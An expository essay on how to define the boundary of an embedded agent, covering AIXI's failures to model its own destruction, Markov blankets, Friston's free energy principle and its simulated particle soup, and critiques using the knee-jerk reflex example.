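# Boundaries and membranes: formal definitions of where an embedded agent ends

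## The problem and the tools

In decision theory and AI theory, an agent is something that takes in information and picks actions in pursuit of a goal. The usual models treat an agent and its environment as separate things connected by two channels, one that brings observations to the agent and one that carries its actions out. Researchers call such models dualist, or Cartesian, after Descartes, who held that mind and matter are different kinds of substance.

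Models that treat an agent as separate from its environment, with labelled channels between the two, do not fit bacteria, people or robots. These are embedded agents, made of the same matter as their surroundings, which can alter or destroy them. Because an embedded agent is part of the world it acts on, its edge is not given in advance, and researchers are trying to define it. Most of their proposals use probability theory. The neuroscientist Karl Friston uses Markov blankets, which are sets of variables that make the inside and outside of a system statistically independent once the values of those variables are known. The AI researcher Andrew Critch based his 2022 definition of a living system's boundary on the same idea. Philosophers disagree about whether a Markov blanket is an edge in the world or only a feature of a model of it.

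### A player outside the game

*Embedded Agents* (Demski and Garrabrant, 2018), the opening post of a series, contrasts two characters. Alexei plays a video game. He sees it only through the screen and acts on it only through the controller, so to him the game is a function from button presses to pictures. He can hold every possible game in his head, and he never has to think about himself because he is not in the game. Emmy lives inside the world she is trying to change and has no controller. She is smaller than her world, so she cannot store a full model of it. She can reason about and rebuild herself, and she is made of the same sort of parts as everything else. *Embedded Agency* (Demski and Garrabrant, 2019), the longer paper that followed, lists the lack of well-defined input and output channels first among the characteristics of an embedded agent.

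Alexei's exact counterpart is AIXI, a formal agent that the computer scientist Marcus Hutter devised as a gold standard for general intelligence. At each step, AIXI sends out an action and gets back an observation and a reward. It considers every computer program that could be producing its observations and discards those whose output contradicts what it has seen. It weights each remaining program by 2 to the power of minus the program's length in bits, so a program ten bits longer gets about a thousandth of the weight. It then takes the action with the highest expected total reward up to a fixed horizon, assuming it will also choose the best action at every later step.

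That last assumption causes the trouble. Each program receives AIXI's actions as input, but the formula that picks those actions is outside every program.

Rob Bensinger's *The Problem with AIXI* (2014) describes what would happen if somebody built AIXI, or a computable approximation of it, and left it alone with an anvil. AIXI would treat dropping the anvil on itself as an action like any other. It can predict what its camera will show next, but its formula keeps computing later actions from memories assumed to be intact. Bensinger considers adding a scanner that reports the state of AIXI's own transistors, but this doesn't help. AIXI could learn to predict the scanner's readings perfectly and would still plan as if the formula determined its future choices, whatever happened to the transistors.

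The obvious fix is training, in which a person punishes AIXI a little whenever it moves towards a cliff. Bensinger replies that some dangers kill without warning. AIXI would also be learning what its trainers punish, which differs from what is deadly once the trainers miss a threat or leave. Another fix adds programs that can halt, with a halt representing death. But AIXI has never experienced a halt, so some shorter program will always fit its experience without halting, and AIXI favours short programs.

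*Death and Suicide in Universal Artificial Intelligence* (Martin, Everitt and Hutter, 2016) shows that AIXI already has something like the second patch. AIXI's definition allows environments in which the probabilities for the next observation and reward add up to less than 1. The paper interprets the shortfall as the probability that the agent dies, meaning that it receives no further observations or rewards, and proves that a reward-maximiser treats death exactly like falling into a state that gives zero reward for ever. So the agent's drive to survive depends on how the designer numbers the rewards. An agent that knows its environment avoids certain death if rewards run from 0 to 1, but seeks it if the designer shifts the same rewards to run from −1 to 0.

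The other consequence is more damaging. AIXI cannot learn from living that it is in danger, because the one event that would favour a risky world over an otherwise identical safe one is its own death. Every danger it survives counts as evidence of safety. Along the history it actually lives through, its estimate of the chance of dying goes to zero, whatever the true risk. (It may go on believing that a cliff it never jumps off would kill it.)

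The common claim that AIXI cannot represent its own destruction needs a qualification, because AIXI can represent the end of its input. But it cannot represent a machine in the world that does its choosing. An anvil might damage that machine and leave it choosing badly, which the formula assumes never happens.

*Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) gives a separate reason for the failure. AIXI is uncomputable in a stronger sense than any environment it considers, so none of its hypotheses describes a world that contains a second AIXI. The theorems about how well it learns therefore don't apply in such a world.

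How much of this is fatal is still an open question. *Formalizing Embeddedness Failures in Universal Artificial Intelligence* (Wyeth and Hutter, 2025) examines the most direct repair, which puts actions and percepts into one stream and predicts the whole stream by the same rules. Wyeth and Hutter note that people usually assume this repair fails, without proving it. They proved that if an adversary picks the actions, the repaired agent can fail to learn even a world that just repeats its last action back to it. If the probabilities are rescaled to add up to 1, the agent learns to predict any deterministic environment in AIXI's class. Nobody knows whether the repaired agent would ever pick the troublesome actions itself. Wyeth and Hutter think reflective AIXI is a better approach. It uses a special oracle to widen the class of hypotheses until the agent is no longer more powerful than the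 worlds it reasons about.

Reflective AIXI still has separate input and output channels, which someone must specify before it can start. At the other extreme, Laurent Orseau and Mark Ring proposed a model in which the agent is only a collection of bits on the tape of the machine that computes the universe. Wyeth and Hutter doubt that a model with so few assumptions makes a useful theory. A definition that could pick out the right bits from the way the tape changes would give an embedded agent a boundary again, without anyone having to specify it by hand.

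There are other reasons to want a formal definition of an agent's boundary. Demski and Garrabrant imagine two robots with the same code and the same experiences. Whether one of them should choose as if it controlled both depends on where it draws the line around "yourself". Critch's *«Boundaries», Part 1* (2022) approaches boundaries from bargaining theory. Standard solutions to a bargaining problem need a disagreement point, the payoff each side gets if talks fail, and they treat it as constant. In practice, the other side can often change it. "Go home and do your own thing" is a fallback only while something protects the home, and Critch's examples of such protection include cell membranes, skin, fences, firewalls and national borders. He also thinks that whether AI will cause human extinction depends largely on whether certain boundaries hold, including those around human bodies and minds.

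### Screening off

The definitions all use a small kit of ideas from probability. The first is conditional independence. Two strangers take the same train to work. If one of them arrives late, the other probably did too, so news about one is news about the other. Now look up the railway's log, which shows that the train ran twenty minutes behind. With the log in hand, hearing about the first passenger tells nothing more about the second. The log screens the two off from each other. In symbols, X and Y are conditionally independent given Z if

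P(x, y | z) = P(x | z) · P(y | z)

for every value the three can take.

Suppose the two strangers also share a taxi from the station. Then the log no longer accounts for everything, and one would like to know how much is left over. Conditional mutual information measures it, in bits, where one bit is what the result of a fair coin flip tells:

I(X; Y | Z) = Σ P(x, y, z) · log₂ [ P(x, y | z) / ( P(x | z) · P(y | z) ) ]

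The sum runs over all combinations of values. When Z screens X off from Y, the fraction in the brackets always equals 1, so its logarithm is 0 and the total is 0. Otherwise the total is positive, and it grows with the amount of information X still provides about Y once Z is known. A small taxi effect gives a small total, which will matter because real boundaries let some information through.

A Markov chain is a sequence of variables in which each one screens off the variables before it from those after it. In snakes and ladders, for example, the odds for a token's next square depend only on its current square, not on how it got there.

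A Bayesian network generalises the row to a graph. Each variable is a node, and arrows run into it from its parents, the variables its probability depends on directly. The arrows may never form a loop. The joint probability of all the variables is the product of each node's probability given its parents. Bruineberg, Dolega and colleagues, in *The Emperor’s New Markov Blankets*, describe the three ways three nodes can be connected. In a chain, the middle node screens off the ends from each other. In a fork, one node has two children and screens them off from each other; the late train is a fork. In a collision, two arrows meet at a common child. The two parents start out independent, but learning about the child makes them dependent.

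### A heater and its blanket

Take a thermostat. The weather affects a sensor, the sensor feeds a controller, and the controller turns on a heater switch, which a person can also turn on with a manual override:

weather → sensor → controller → heater switch ← manual override

Write w, s, c, h and o for the weather, sensor, controller, heater switch and override. The network then claims that

P(w, s, c, h, o) = P(w) · P(s | w) · P(c | s) · P(o) · P(h | c, o)

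The first three nodes (weather, sensor and controller) form a Markov chain. For example, suppose cold and mild days are equally likely, the sensor is right 90% of the time, and the controller does what the sensor calls for 80% of the time. The controller is then on with probability 0.9 × 0.8 + 0.1 × 0.2 = 0.74 on a cold day and 0.26 on a mild day, so the weather provides about 0.17 bits of information about the controller. But if the sensor shows cold, the controller is on with probability 0.8 whether the day is cold or the sensor is wrong. Once the sensor reading is known, the weather provides no further information about the controller.

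The other end of the network behaves differently. Averaged over the weather, the controller is on half the time, like a fair coin. Let the override be a fair coin too, and let the switch be on when either of them is. Four combinations of controller and override are equally likely, and three of them turn the switch on. The controller is on in two of those three. With the sensor unread, the probabilities come out like this:

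| What one knows | Probability that the controller is on |
|---|---|
| nothing | 1/2 |
| the override is on | 1/2 |
| the switch is on | 2/3 |
| the switch is on and so is the override | 1/2 |
| the switch is on and the override is off | 1 |

The controller and the override are independent until the state of the switch is known. If the switch is on and the override is off, the controller must have turned it on. If the switch and the override are both on, the override explains the switch, and the probability that the controller was active falls back to one half. Statisticians call this explaining away. The mutual information between the controller and the override is 0 bits, and it rises to about 0.19 bits given the state of the switch.

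To make the controller independent of the rest of the network, we therefore have to know the states of the sensor, the switch and the override. The probability of c given all the other variables depends only on the factors that contain c, since the others cancel. Those factors are P(c | s) and P(h | c, o), and their only other variables are s, h and o, so the weather makes no difference once these three are known.

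In any Bayesian network, a node's Markov blanket, which Judea Pearl introduced in 1988, consists of its parents, its children and its children's other parents, the co-parents. It is the smallest set that the graph guarantees will screen the node off from all the rest. Bruineberg and colleagues give an example with twenty variables, in which one node has two parents, two children and two co-parents. Anyone who knows the values of those six can ignore the other thirteen when estimating the node's value. Statisticians ordinarily use the blanket for this kind of calculation.

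People forget the co-parents, which are the strange part of a Markov blanket. The override never acts on the controller and could be a button in another building. It belongs to the controller's blanket because, once the switch's state is known, the override's state gives further information about the controller. A blanket therefore need not surround a thing the way skin does.

The drawing also left out a loop, in which the heater warms the room and the room warms the sensor. A Bayesian network cannot contain that loop but, as Bruineberg and colleagues note of cyclical models generally, one can unroll it in time by giving each variable a separate node for each moment. The switch at noon then affects the sensor a minute later, and no arrow points backwards in time. If the model leaves nothing out, the state of the whole system from minute to minute is a Markov chain.

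### Five tests

A definition of where an embedded agent ends has to do more than find a set of variables that screens off another set. It should pass five tests.

1. It uses only facts about the world's dynamics, meaning the way one state of the world leads to the next. If the edge shifts when an observer picks different variables for the model, the observer drew it. Critch asks for a boundary that does not rest wholly on the living system's own judgement either.

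2. It tells agents from rocks. The middle of a rock exchanges heat and force with the world only through the rock's outer layers, so those layers screen it off quite well. Nobody thinks a rock perceives or acts.

3. It follows a thing that moves and exchanges matter. A person walks across the room, breathes, eats and sheds skin. A fixed region of space loses her at the first step, and a fixed list of atoms loses her more slowly. Critch wants boundaries that can flex over time for this sort of reason.

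4. It tells perception from action. Conditional independence is symmetrical: if Z screens X off from Y, it screens Y off from X. The bare fact that a blanket separates inside from outside does not show which parts of it carry influence in and which carry influence out, and the dualist model had that distinction for free.

5. It tolerates leaks. Heat passes through skin, and so do X-rays and loud music. If a definition demands that the conditional mutual information across the boundary be exactly zero, it will find almost no agents anywhere, so it needs some way to say how much leakage is too much.

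## A simulated soup of particles: the blanket in active inference

Karl Friston's free energy principle describes anything that persists as if it perceived and acted. Its inside behaves as if it inferred the causes of its sensations, and it moves as if to make those sensations expected. Friston calls this active inference. The description requires a boundary between inside and outside, and in *Life as we know it* (2013), Friston argued that such a boundary arises almost inevitably from physics. If particles affect each other only at short range, distant particles can affect each other only through the particles between them, which should form a Markov blanket. He supported the argument with a simulation he called a primordial soup.

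### Finding an inside

The soup has 128 particles, which Friston likens to large molecules. Each has a position, a velocity and an electrochemical state made of three numbers. These numbers follow a chaotic pattern (a Lorenz attractor) at a speed that differs between particles, and they respond to the average state of all particles within one unit of distance. Particles repel each other strongly at close range and attract each other weakly when their electrochemical states agree. Friction slows them, noise disturbs their motion, and a further force pulls them all towards the centre. Friston then picked a third of the particles at random and stopped them from influencing the electrochemistry of any other particle. These closed particles still respond to their neighbours, and still repel and attract them.

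With some settings the particles behave like a gas, freeze into something like a crystal, or collide so violently that the soup never settles. Friston reports that with most settings the soup settles after about 1,000 simulated seconds into a state where the particles keep jostling but their long-run statistics stay the same. He ran the simulation for 2,048 seconds and looked for a blanket as follows.

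1. He listed which particles affect which in a table of 128 rows and 128 columns, called an adjacency matrix. Two particles count as linked if they came within range at any time in the last 256 seconds. A closed particle's column stays empty.

2. He extended the links to co-parents. With A for the table and Aᵀ for the same table with rows and columns swapped, he computed B = A + Aᵀ + AᵀA. The three terms pick out a particle's children, parents and co-parents, as in the heater example.

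3. He scored every particle by how deep it sits in the densest tangle of links. One can get these scores by giving every particle the same score, replacing each with the sum of the scores of the particles that B links to it, rescaling, and repeating until nothing changes. The eight particles with the highest scores became the inside.

4. Everything else that B links to those eight became the blanket. Friston called a blanket particle sensory if some outside particle affects it, and active if none does.

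The eight internal particles sit close together, surrounded by the blanket. The active particles lie under the sensory ones, and Friston compares this to the skeleton that supports a cell's membrane. He counts 82 external particles, which leaves 38 for the blanket.

Friston then tested whether the internal particles carried information about the external ones. He reduced the electrochemical activity of the eight internal particles over the last 512 seconds to 32 patterns and measured how well these predicted the movement of each external particle. For comparison, he reversed the external record in time, which destroys any real connection. Five of the 82 external particles scored higher than the best score from the reversed record. Friston gives the probability of this happening by chance as 0.00052, but that is the binomial probability of six or more such successes. For five or more it is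 about 0.0034. Both figures also assume that the 82 particles move independently, which is unlikely in a crowded soup. Still, the best-predicted particle was the one furthest from the inside, so the correlation crossed the whole soup.

In a last experiment he closed the internal, sensory or active particles and watched for 512 seconds. Each time the structure fell apart. When he closed the active particles, for example, the soup expelled them from its interior and the sensory particles moved in.

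Friston had to make several choices by hand. The most obvious is the size of the inside, which he set at eight particles, though nothing in the soup determines that it should be eight rather than five or twenty. (Later algorithms try to learn the partition from data.) He acknowledges that a system can have many blankets, such as those of an animal, its organs, its cells and their nuclei. He also chose the 256-second window and assumed a steady state. Real organisms grow and die, and he grants that real systems are at best steady for a while.

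The table of links also involves an unstated choice to record electrochemical influence but leave out some of the mechanics. Friston writes that physical and electrochemical influences share one table because both depend on closeness, but a closed particle's column is empty even though the particle still pushes its neighbours. By definition, no outside particle affects an active particle. Closeness is mutual, so the only outside particles an active particle can affect are closed ones, and those push it back. If Friston had counted these pushes, no active particle would act directly on the outside.

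The neat layering also results largely from the rule. Any particle that affects a child of the inside is a co-parent, so it belongs to the blanket. No external particle can therefore affect a child of the inside, and every child is classed as active. In the soup, every immediate neighbour of an internal particle is its child unless the internal particle is closed, and Friston says that no simulation ever produced a closed one. The sensory particles must then form the next ring out and affect the inside only through the active ring, which is an odd position for sense organs.

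### From links to a steady state

The rule about parents, children and co-parents is a theorem about graphs without loops. The soup has many loops, because most particles and their neighbours affect each other. Friston, Da Costa and Parr (2020), in *Some interesting observations on the free energy principle*, acknowledge that the usual rule does not apply directly to such couplings.

From 2019 Friston and his collaborators have defined the blanket differently. Suppose one lets a system run for a very long time and records the fraction of time it spends in each combination of states. If those fractions settle down, they form the steady-state density, p. Write μ for the internal states, η for the external states and b for the blanket states, sensory and active together. Then b is a Markov blanket if

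p(μ, η | b) = p(μ | b) · p(η | b)

This is ordinary screening off, with all three states read at the same instant. It concerns which things are correlated in snapshots, whereas the old definition concerns which things act on which others. Both definitions have stayed in use. *Is the Free-Energy Principle a Formal Theory of Semantics?* (2020) still defines the blanket by missing connections, and describes it as something "we use to stipulatively individuate a system".

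### What the principle derives

The free energy principle starts from such a blanket and a steady state, and assumes both. Define the surprisal of a state x as S(x) = −ln p(x), so that rare states have high surprisal. One can then write the average motion of the system as

f(x) = (Q − Γ) ∇S(x)

where ∇S points in the direction in which surprisal rises fastest. Γ is the strength of the noise, and the term with Γ carries the system downhill towards its more probable states. Q carries it sideways, around contours of equal probability, and is known as the solenoidal flow. A system with solenoidal flow is like water circling a drain.

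The next step needs the blanket. If certain parts of Q are zero, so that no solenoidal flow runs between the inside and the outside, internal and active states move downhill on the surprisal of the inside and the blanket alone.

Then comes the interpretation. For every state of the blanket there is an average internal state, and there is also a probability distribution over external states. If one can match the two up, each average internal state serves as a label for a distribution over the outside, and Friston reads that label as a belief. The free energy is

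F = S(μ, b) + D

where D measures the gap between the belief that the internal state encodes and the true distribution of the external states given the blanket. D is never negative, so F is never smaller than the surprisal. Statisticians lower this same quantity when they do approximate Bayesian inference. If D stays roughly constant, a system that slides towards low surprisal also slides towards low free energy, and so looks as if it were doing inference. Critch objects to this emphasis on minimising free energy.

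Friston and colleagues claim only that the system can always be read as if it were performing inference, and they limit this reading to averages over many occasions. They compare this to the way neuroscientists average a brain's responses to a repeated stimulus.

### Do missing links make a blanket?

The 2013 argument needs a system with no direct link between inside and outside to have a Markov blanket in the statistical sense. Three variables are enough to check this. Let an external variable e drive a blanket variable b, and let b drive an internal variable i, with no influence in the other direction:

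de = −e dt + √2 dW₁

db = (−b + e) dt + √2 dW₂

di = (−i + b) dt + √2 dW₃

Each variable decays towards zero at a rate of 1, and each dW is independent random noise. The variables could be the heater's weather, sensor and controller, except that each one now depends on its own past, because its value fades instead of resetting.

In the steady state the variances and covariances stop changing, which gives one simple equation for each. The covariance of e and i, for example, shrinks at twice its own value and grows by the covariance of e and b, so it must be half of the latter. Solving them all gives a variance of 1 for e and 3/2 for b, and covariances of 1/2 for e and b, 1/4 for e and i, and 7/8 for b and i. All the variables are Gaussian, so e and i are independent given b exactly when their covariance given b is zero. It is

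1/4 − (1/2 × 7/8) / (3/2) = −1/24

So b is not a Markov blanket, although everything that passes from e to i passes through b.

The leak arises because the internal variable i is a fading record of b's past, which the present value of b does not contain. Suppose b is at 1 now. If e is high, it has probably been pushing b upwards, so b was probably lower a moment ago and i is probably lower too. We can therefore still learn something about e from i. If we also knew the whole past of b, the leak would disappear.

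The severity depends on the strength of the coupling. If we multiply both links by the same number, the information that i provides about e is as follows.

| Strength of both links | Bits about e from i, with b unknown | Bits about e from i, with b known |
|---|---|---|
| 1/2 | 0.0025 | 0.00001 |
| 1 | 0.024 | 0.0011 |
| 3 | 0.110 | 0.098 |

With weak links, b is a very good blanket, and a definition that tolerates small leaks would accept it. With strong links, knowing b hardly helps.

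Now suppose that e and b influence each other equally strongly, as do b and i. The links have to be weaker, say 1/2, because at full strength the variables would grow without bound. The covariance of e and i is now 1/2, those of e with b and b with i are both 1, and the variance of b is 2. Given b, the covariance of e and i is 1/2 − (1 × 1)/2 = 0, so symmetrical coupling gives an exact blanket.

*A Technical Critique of Some Parts of the Free Energy Principle* (Biehl, Pollock and Kanai, 2020) proves that a system can lack every link Friston's scheme forbids and still have no blanket, and that a system can have a blanket even when the inside and outside are directly linked. Its counterexamples use four variables, one each for external, sensory, active and internal. In the first, the forbidden links are all absent, every permitted link has a strength of −2/3, and every variable decays at a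 rate of 1. Once the sensory and active variables are known, the external and internal variables still have a correlation of about 0.15, or roughly 0.017 bits of mutual information. In the second, the external and internal variables influence each other directly, with a strength of about −0.08, but are independent given the sensory and active variables.

Biehl and colleagues also showed that the 2013 lemma that a suitable free energy always exists is false as stated, even for systems that satisfy both definitions of a blanket. Where the free energy does exist, the "belief" that the inside encodes can be arbitrarily far from the true distribution of the outside. These results concern the 2013 version, in which the internal state itself encodes the belief. Later versions assign the belief to the most likely internal state given the blanket. Biehl and colleagues exempt these versions from the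 proof, but they question why the inside should be said to hold the belief, since this state is computed from the blanket state and cannot carry more information about the outside than the blanket does.

In their reply, Friston and colleagues concede the main point, that missing links do not in general produce a blanket. They write that the principle applies only to systems with both missing links and a blanket, and that the critique is understandable because early presentations did not make this explicit. They also argue that a constant gap between belief and truth makes no difference, because adding a constant to a landscape does not change its slopes, but they say that nothing guarantees the gap is constant.

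Their repair forbids solenoidal flow between the internal and active states on one side and the external and sensory states on the other. This excludes the one-way chain, where the entry of Q that connects e with i is −1/4 although no link joins them. It therefore also excludes ordinary systems such as a thermometer, which registers the weather without affecting it.

### How rare are blankets?

If the principle applies only to systems with both properties, it matters how many such systems there are. Aguilera, Millidge and colleagues (2021), in *How particular is the physics of the free energy principle?*, examined linear systems with weak links, the simplest case in which one can check every step. They expanded the equations in powers of the link strengths. If one counts only terms of the first order, every system with the right missing links has a blanket. At the second order, a leftover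 term appears between inside and outside, which in units of the noise is

−¼ × (sensory → external × sensory → internal + active → external × active → internal)

where each arrow stands for the strength of that link. With all four links at 0.1 the leftover is −0.005, against entries of about 1 for each variable with itself. That is tiny, but it disappears only if the two products happen to cancel or some of the links are absent. Circular loops, in which influence runs from outside to sensory to inside to active and back out, have no second-order term, but they generally leak once the links get stronger. Perfectly symmetrical links are the exception at any strength.

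The principle also requires that Q produce no solenoidal flow between the four groups of states, and this condition is harder to meet. Aguilera and colleagues found that such flow disappears only when all the coupling between groups is symmetrical, so that only processes inside a group can keep the system away from equilibrium. Living things lack this symmetry. A cell takes in food and expels waste, and its membrane has different chemistry on its two faces.

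Their second objection applies even where there is an exact blanket. The principle describes the average flow given the blanket, and Aguilera and colleagues argue that this is a poor guide to what a system does. In the symmetrical three-variable system, the best guess about e, given b, is b/2. The average flow of e given b is always zero, because decay contributes −b/2 and the push of the blanket contributes b/2. But b moves back towards zero at an average rate of b/2, so the best guess changes at a rate of −b/4, which doesn't match the average flow. In another example from the paper, a system of two variables spirals inwards to rest while its average flow, given the blanket, points outwards.

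In *Some Minimal Notes on Notation and Minima*, Ramstead and Sakthivadivel (2022) welcomed the critique and discussed the ambiguity it described in earlier papers about how the most likely state moves. They argued that Aguilera and colleagues had misread how surprisal and free energy relate, especially in their slopes and minima.

Heins and Da Costa (2022) address the question of rarity in *Sparse coupling and Markov blankets*. They agree that missing links do not guarantee a blanket, and they derive the exact condition under which missing links are enough. In a linear system with the repaired form of Q, the solenoidal flow between external and sensory states, multiplied by the statistical dependence between sensory and internal states, must be zero. In a large system whose parts interact only with near neighbours, both of these matrices might consist mostly of zeros. The probability that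 their product is zero would then approach 1 as the system grows.

This argument is reasonable, but it depends on the solenoidal flow being local, which local links do not guarantee. In the one-way chain, all links are local, yet the solenoidal flow still connects the two ends. Heins and Da Costa say that whether such systems are rare depends on what one assumes about the systems nature produces, and they leave the question open.

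Later proponents have been more confident. *On Bayesian Mechanics* (2022) claims that essentially all physical systems have Markov blankets, and its journal version says that, for a very general class of systems, the probability of finding at least an approximate one tends to 1 as the system grows. It also says that the principle applies "vacuously" to linear systems and reveals nothing particularly interesting about them. This somewhat weakens the critique by Aguilera and colleagues, but it also means that the principle offers little in the cases where outsiders can most easily check it. *How do inner screens enable imaginative experience?* (2025) still uses the statistical definition and claims that any physical thing looks as if it infers the properties of its surroundings.

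### Rocks and pendulums

If nearly everything has a blanket, as proponents claim, then having one cannot be what makes something an agent. *On Markov blankets and hierarchical self-organisation* (2020) suggests that in a world where signals depend on distance, blankets are "synonymous with existence", which would mean that rocks have them too.

A rock may fit the definition of a blanket even better than a cell does. In the linear case, exact blankets go with symmetrical coupling, and the layers of a rock at a steady temperature pass heat to each other about equally readily in both directions. A candle flame takes in fuel and oxygen and keeps its shape, but Friston said in 2013 that it has no blanket, because the flow of gas destroys any pattern of contacts between its molecules almost at once.

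Friston conjectured that living things have the blankets with the lowest entropy, meaning those whose states vary least, but then noticed that a petrified stone would meet this criterion better than they do. He answered that living systems move among many states but keep returning to a limited number of them, and that the solenoidal flow, which he had largely ignored, might be central to explaining this. That fits awkwardly with later work, in which proponents had to rule out some of the solenoidal flow to get a blanket at all.

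Pendulums are a harder case than rocks because they move. In the seventeenth century Christiaan Huygens noticed that pendulum clocks hanging from the same beam fall into step through tiny movements of the beam. If one clock is the inside, the other the outside and the beam the blanket, then the inside tracks the outside through the blanket, and one can describe the first clock as inferring what the second is doing. Friston used the clocks in 2013 to illustrate how the inside of his soup could predict distant events.

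In *The Markov blankets of life*, Kirchhoff, Parr, Friston and colleagues (2018) accept that the clocks fit the description but deny that they are autonomous. They call what the clocks do "mere active inference". Living systems perform "adaptive active inference", which also requires a generative model with temporal depth. A generative model specifies how hidden causes produce sensations, and it has temporal depth if it covers the future consequences of the system's own actions. A pendulum responds only to how the beam is moving now, whereas a mouse can choose between two tunnels based on where each one leads.

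This criterion probably does separate mice from clocks, but the distinction depends on the model, not the blanket. It also applies only after someone has decided what the system is, so Friston could not have used it to choose the eight particles.

Another problem is what counts as having a model. Friston and colleagues say that, in the mathematics of the principle, the generative model is simply the steady-state density over external and blanket states. Two clocks on a beam have such a density, and so does a rock in a field. If a mouse's model is something more, such as a structure in its brain that it uses to choose, we need a separate account of that structure.

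*The Problem of Meaning* (2022) lists pendulums, pebbles and Watt governors (the spinning weights that regulate a steam engine) among the things that people have described as minimising free energy. It examines whether doing so is enough for autonomy, which it ties to habits. Habits, which a pebble lacks, are patterns of activity that keep themselves going and give an agent something to care about.

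*The anticipating brain is not a scientist* (2016) interprets the "inference" in the simulated soup as a natural consequence of ordinary mechanical and electrochemical interactions. It takes the blanket to show that the inside and the outside are directly coupled, whereas others had taken the inside to be shut off from the world and left to guess at it.

The free energy principle covers a mouse and a stone equally well, so it is not much use to someone who wants to know where an agent ends and needs a definition that gives different answers for the two. Its breadth can fairly be defended if the principle is treated as physics. *How do inner screens enable imaginative experience?* compares it to the principle of least action, from which physicists derive the motion of both planets and billiard balls, and physicists don't consider it a flaw that least action fails to tell a planet from a ball.

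## The knee-jerk reflex: does the boundary depend on the observer?

Friston chose the size of the inside in his simulated soup of particles and decided which forces counted as links. Bruineberg and colleagues think the problem is not limited to a rough first simulation, because anyone who uses a Markov blanket to find where an agent ends has already made the choices that decide where the blanket will fall. Their article, published in *Behavioral and Brain Sciences* in 2022 with 35 commentaries and a reply, uses the knee-jerk reflex as its main example.

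### Seven variables

A doctor taps the tendon below a patient's kneecap with a small hammer. The tap stretches the big muscle at the front of the thigh, a sensory signal runs to motor neurons in the spinal cord, and those neurons make the muscle contract, so the leg kicks. The patient's brain doesn't have to do anything. But the patient can also kick on purpose, by sending a command from the cortex to the same spinal neurons, and somebody else can move the leg by pushing it. Bruineberg and colleagues draw this as a Bayesian network with seven variables:

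doctor's intention → hammer → spinal neurons ← cortical command ← patient's intention

spinal neurons → kick ← push

Every node in such a network has a Markov blanket, and so does every group of nodes. Bruineberg and colleagues work out the first two rows of the table below, and the rest follow from the same rule about parents, children and co-parents.

| What one takes as the inside | Its blanket | What is left outside |
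|---|---|---|
| cortical command | patient's intention, spinal neurons, hammer | doctor's intention, kick, push |
| spinal neurons | cortical command, hammer, kick, push | both intentions |
| patient's intention, cortical command, spinal neurons | hammer, kick, push | doctor's intention |
| the same three and the kick | hammer, push | doctor's intention |
| hammer | doctor's intention, spinal neurons, cortical command | patient's intention, kick, push |

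### Somebody has to pick the inside

Bruineberg and colleagues argued most plainly in an earlier version of the article that a blanket does not determine what is inside and what is outside, because one can only look for a blanket after choosing what counts as inside.

The network is very little help in making this choice. Swapping the doctor's intention with the patient's, and the hammer with the cortical command, leaves every arrow in place, so no rule based only on the arrows could identify the patient. The hammer has as good a blanket as the cortex does, and the hammer's blanket includes the cortex.

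They made a similar check on their network of twenty variables. When they moved the inside from one node to another, they got a different blanket. Two of the variables stood for observations, which are what a researcher measures, and neither was in either blanket. So the states that the rule labels "sensory" need not be states that anybody senses or records.

The soup has the same problem on a larger scale. There are about 1.4 trillion ways to choose eight particles out of 128, and each choice has its own blanket. Friston and several co-authors accept this in a 2021 paper on blankets in the brain, which Bruineberg and colleagues quote. They write that "there is no pretense that there is any unique particular partition", and that starting from different internal states would give a different partition.

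### The hammer as a sense organ

Suppose we take the cortical command as the inside, on the ground that the patient's agency must be somewhere in the brain. The spinal neurons are its child, and the hammer also acts on the spinal neurons, so the hammer is a co-parent and belongs to the blanket. Friston's rule from the soup counts a member of the blanket as sensory if something outside acts on it, and as active otherwise. The doctor's intention acts on the hammer, which makes the hammer a sensory state of the patient. (Nothing acts on the patient's intention in this network, so by the same rule it is an active state.)

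If we take the spinal neurons as the internal states instead of the cortical command, the kick becomes an active state, as one would want, but so does the push. A stranger's shove to the patient's leg then counts as part of how the patient acts on the world. Bruineberg and colleagues say that the push has the same formal properties in the network as any internal cause of the movement. An account of agency should separate what the agent does from what happens to it, but this blanket classes both as active states.

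If we drop the co-parents, the remaining variables no longer screen off the inside from the outside, as with the heater's override. Several papers on active inference drop them without comment, and describe the blanket as the parents of the inside, which sense, and its children, which act. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the hammer strikes on half of all occasions and makes the neurons fire nine times out of ten. The cortex sends a command on a quarter of occasions, independently of the doctor, and the command always works. If we know only that the neurons fired, there is a 43% chance that the cortex sent a command. If we then learn that the hammer struck, the chance falls to 27%, and if we learn that it didn't strike, the chance rises to 100%.

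So someone defending Markov blankets can keep the hammer in the blanket and accept a very odd boundary, or remove it and lose the conditional independence that was the only reason for drawing the boundary there. Bruineberg and colleagues take this as a sign that conditional independence may be the wrong tool for finding where agents end.

This is a good argument against applying the rule to whatever network is at hand. It is a weaker argument against blankets in general, because some of the oddity comes from the choice of seven variables. In the fourth row of the table, the inside is everything that belongs to the patient, and the blanket is the hammer and the push. Those are the two things that touch the patient, so it is not absurd to treat them as the patient's boundary with the world. Skin would be a better boundary, but the network has no variable for it.

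### Is there a nearest cause?

A defender could therefore say that the model is too simple, an objection Bruineberg and colleagues consider themselves. The hammer acts on the spinal neurons indirectly. It hits a tendon, the muscle stretches, and a signal travels up a sensory nerve. If we add that nerve signal to the network, between the hammer and the neurons, it replaces the hammer in the cortical command's blanket. Similarly, if we add the muscle's contraction between the neurons and the kick, the push drops out of the neurons' blanket.

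Both problems are gone, but we have no rule for when to stop refining. The nerve signal acts on the neurons through chemicals released at a synapse, and those chemicals act by opening channels in a membrane. Bruineberg and colleagues quote the philosopher Michael Anderson, who could find no way to stop this regress before it reached the chemicals at the nearest synapse or the ions at the last gate. Each refinement moves the edge of the agent further in. Separating sensory states from external states depends on separating the nearest cause from more distant ones, so if there is no nearest cause, the edge has no fixed place.

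They add that the usual way of choosing a model does not aim to find one. Statisticians keep the model that best balances accurate prediction of the data against complexity. A model that lumps thousands of neurons into one node will be chosen unless the data require finer detail. A researcher with brain scans cannot model the firing of single neurons, because a scan averages over small blocks of tissue. So where a researcher finds the blanket depends partly on her instrument and how many measurements she took.

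Averaging can also destroy a blanket. Suppose the doctor always taps, softly half the time and hard the other half. A soft tap produces a weak nerve signal, after which the leg kicks 20% of the time, and a hard tap produces a strong signal, after which it kicks 80% of the time. If we record the strength of the signal, knowing the doctor's intention doesn't help us predict the kick any better. If we record only whether there was a signal, the answer is always yes, and knowing the doctor's intention gives us about 0.28 bits of information about the kick. The nerve therefore screens off the doctor from the leg only in the first set of records, though the patient is the same in both.

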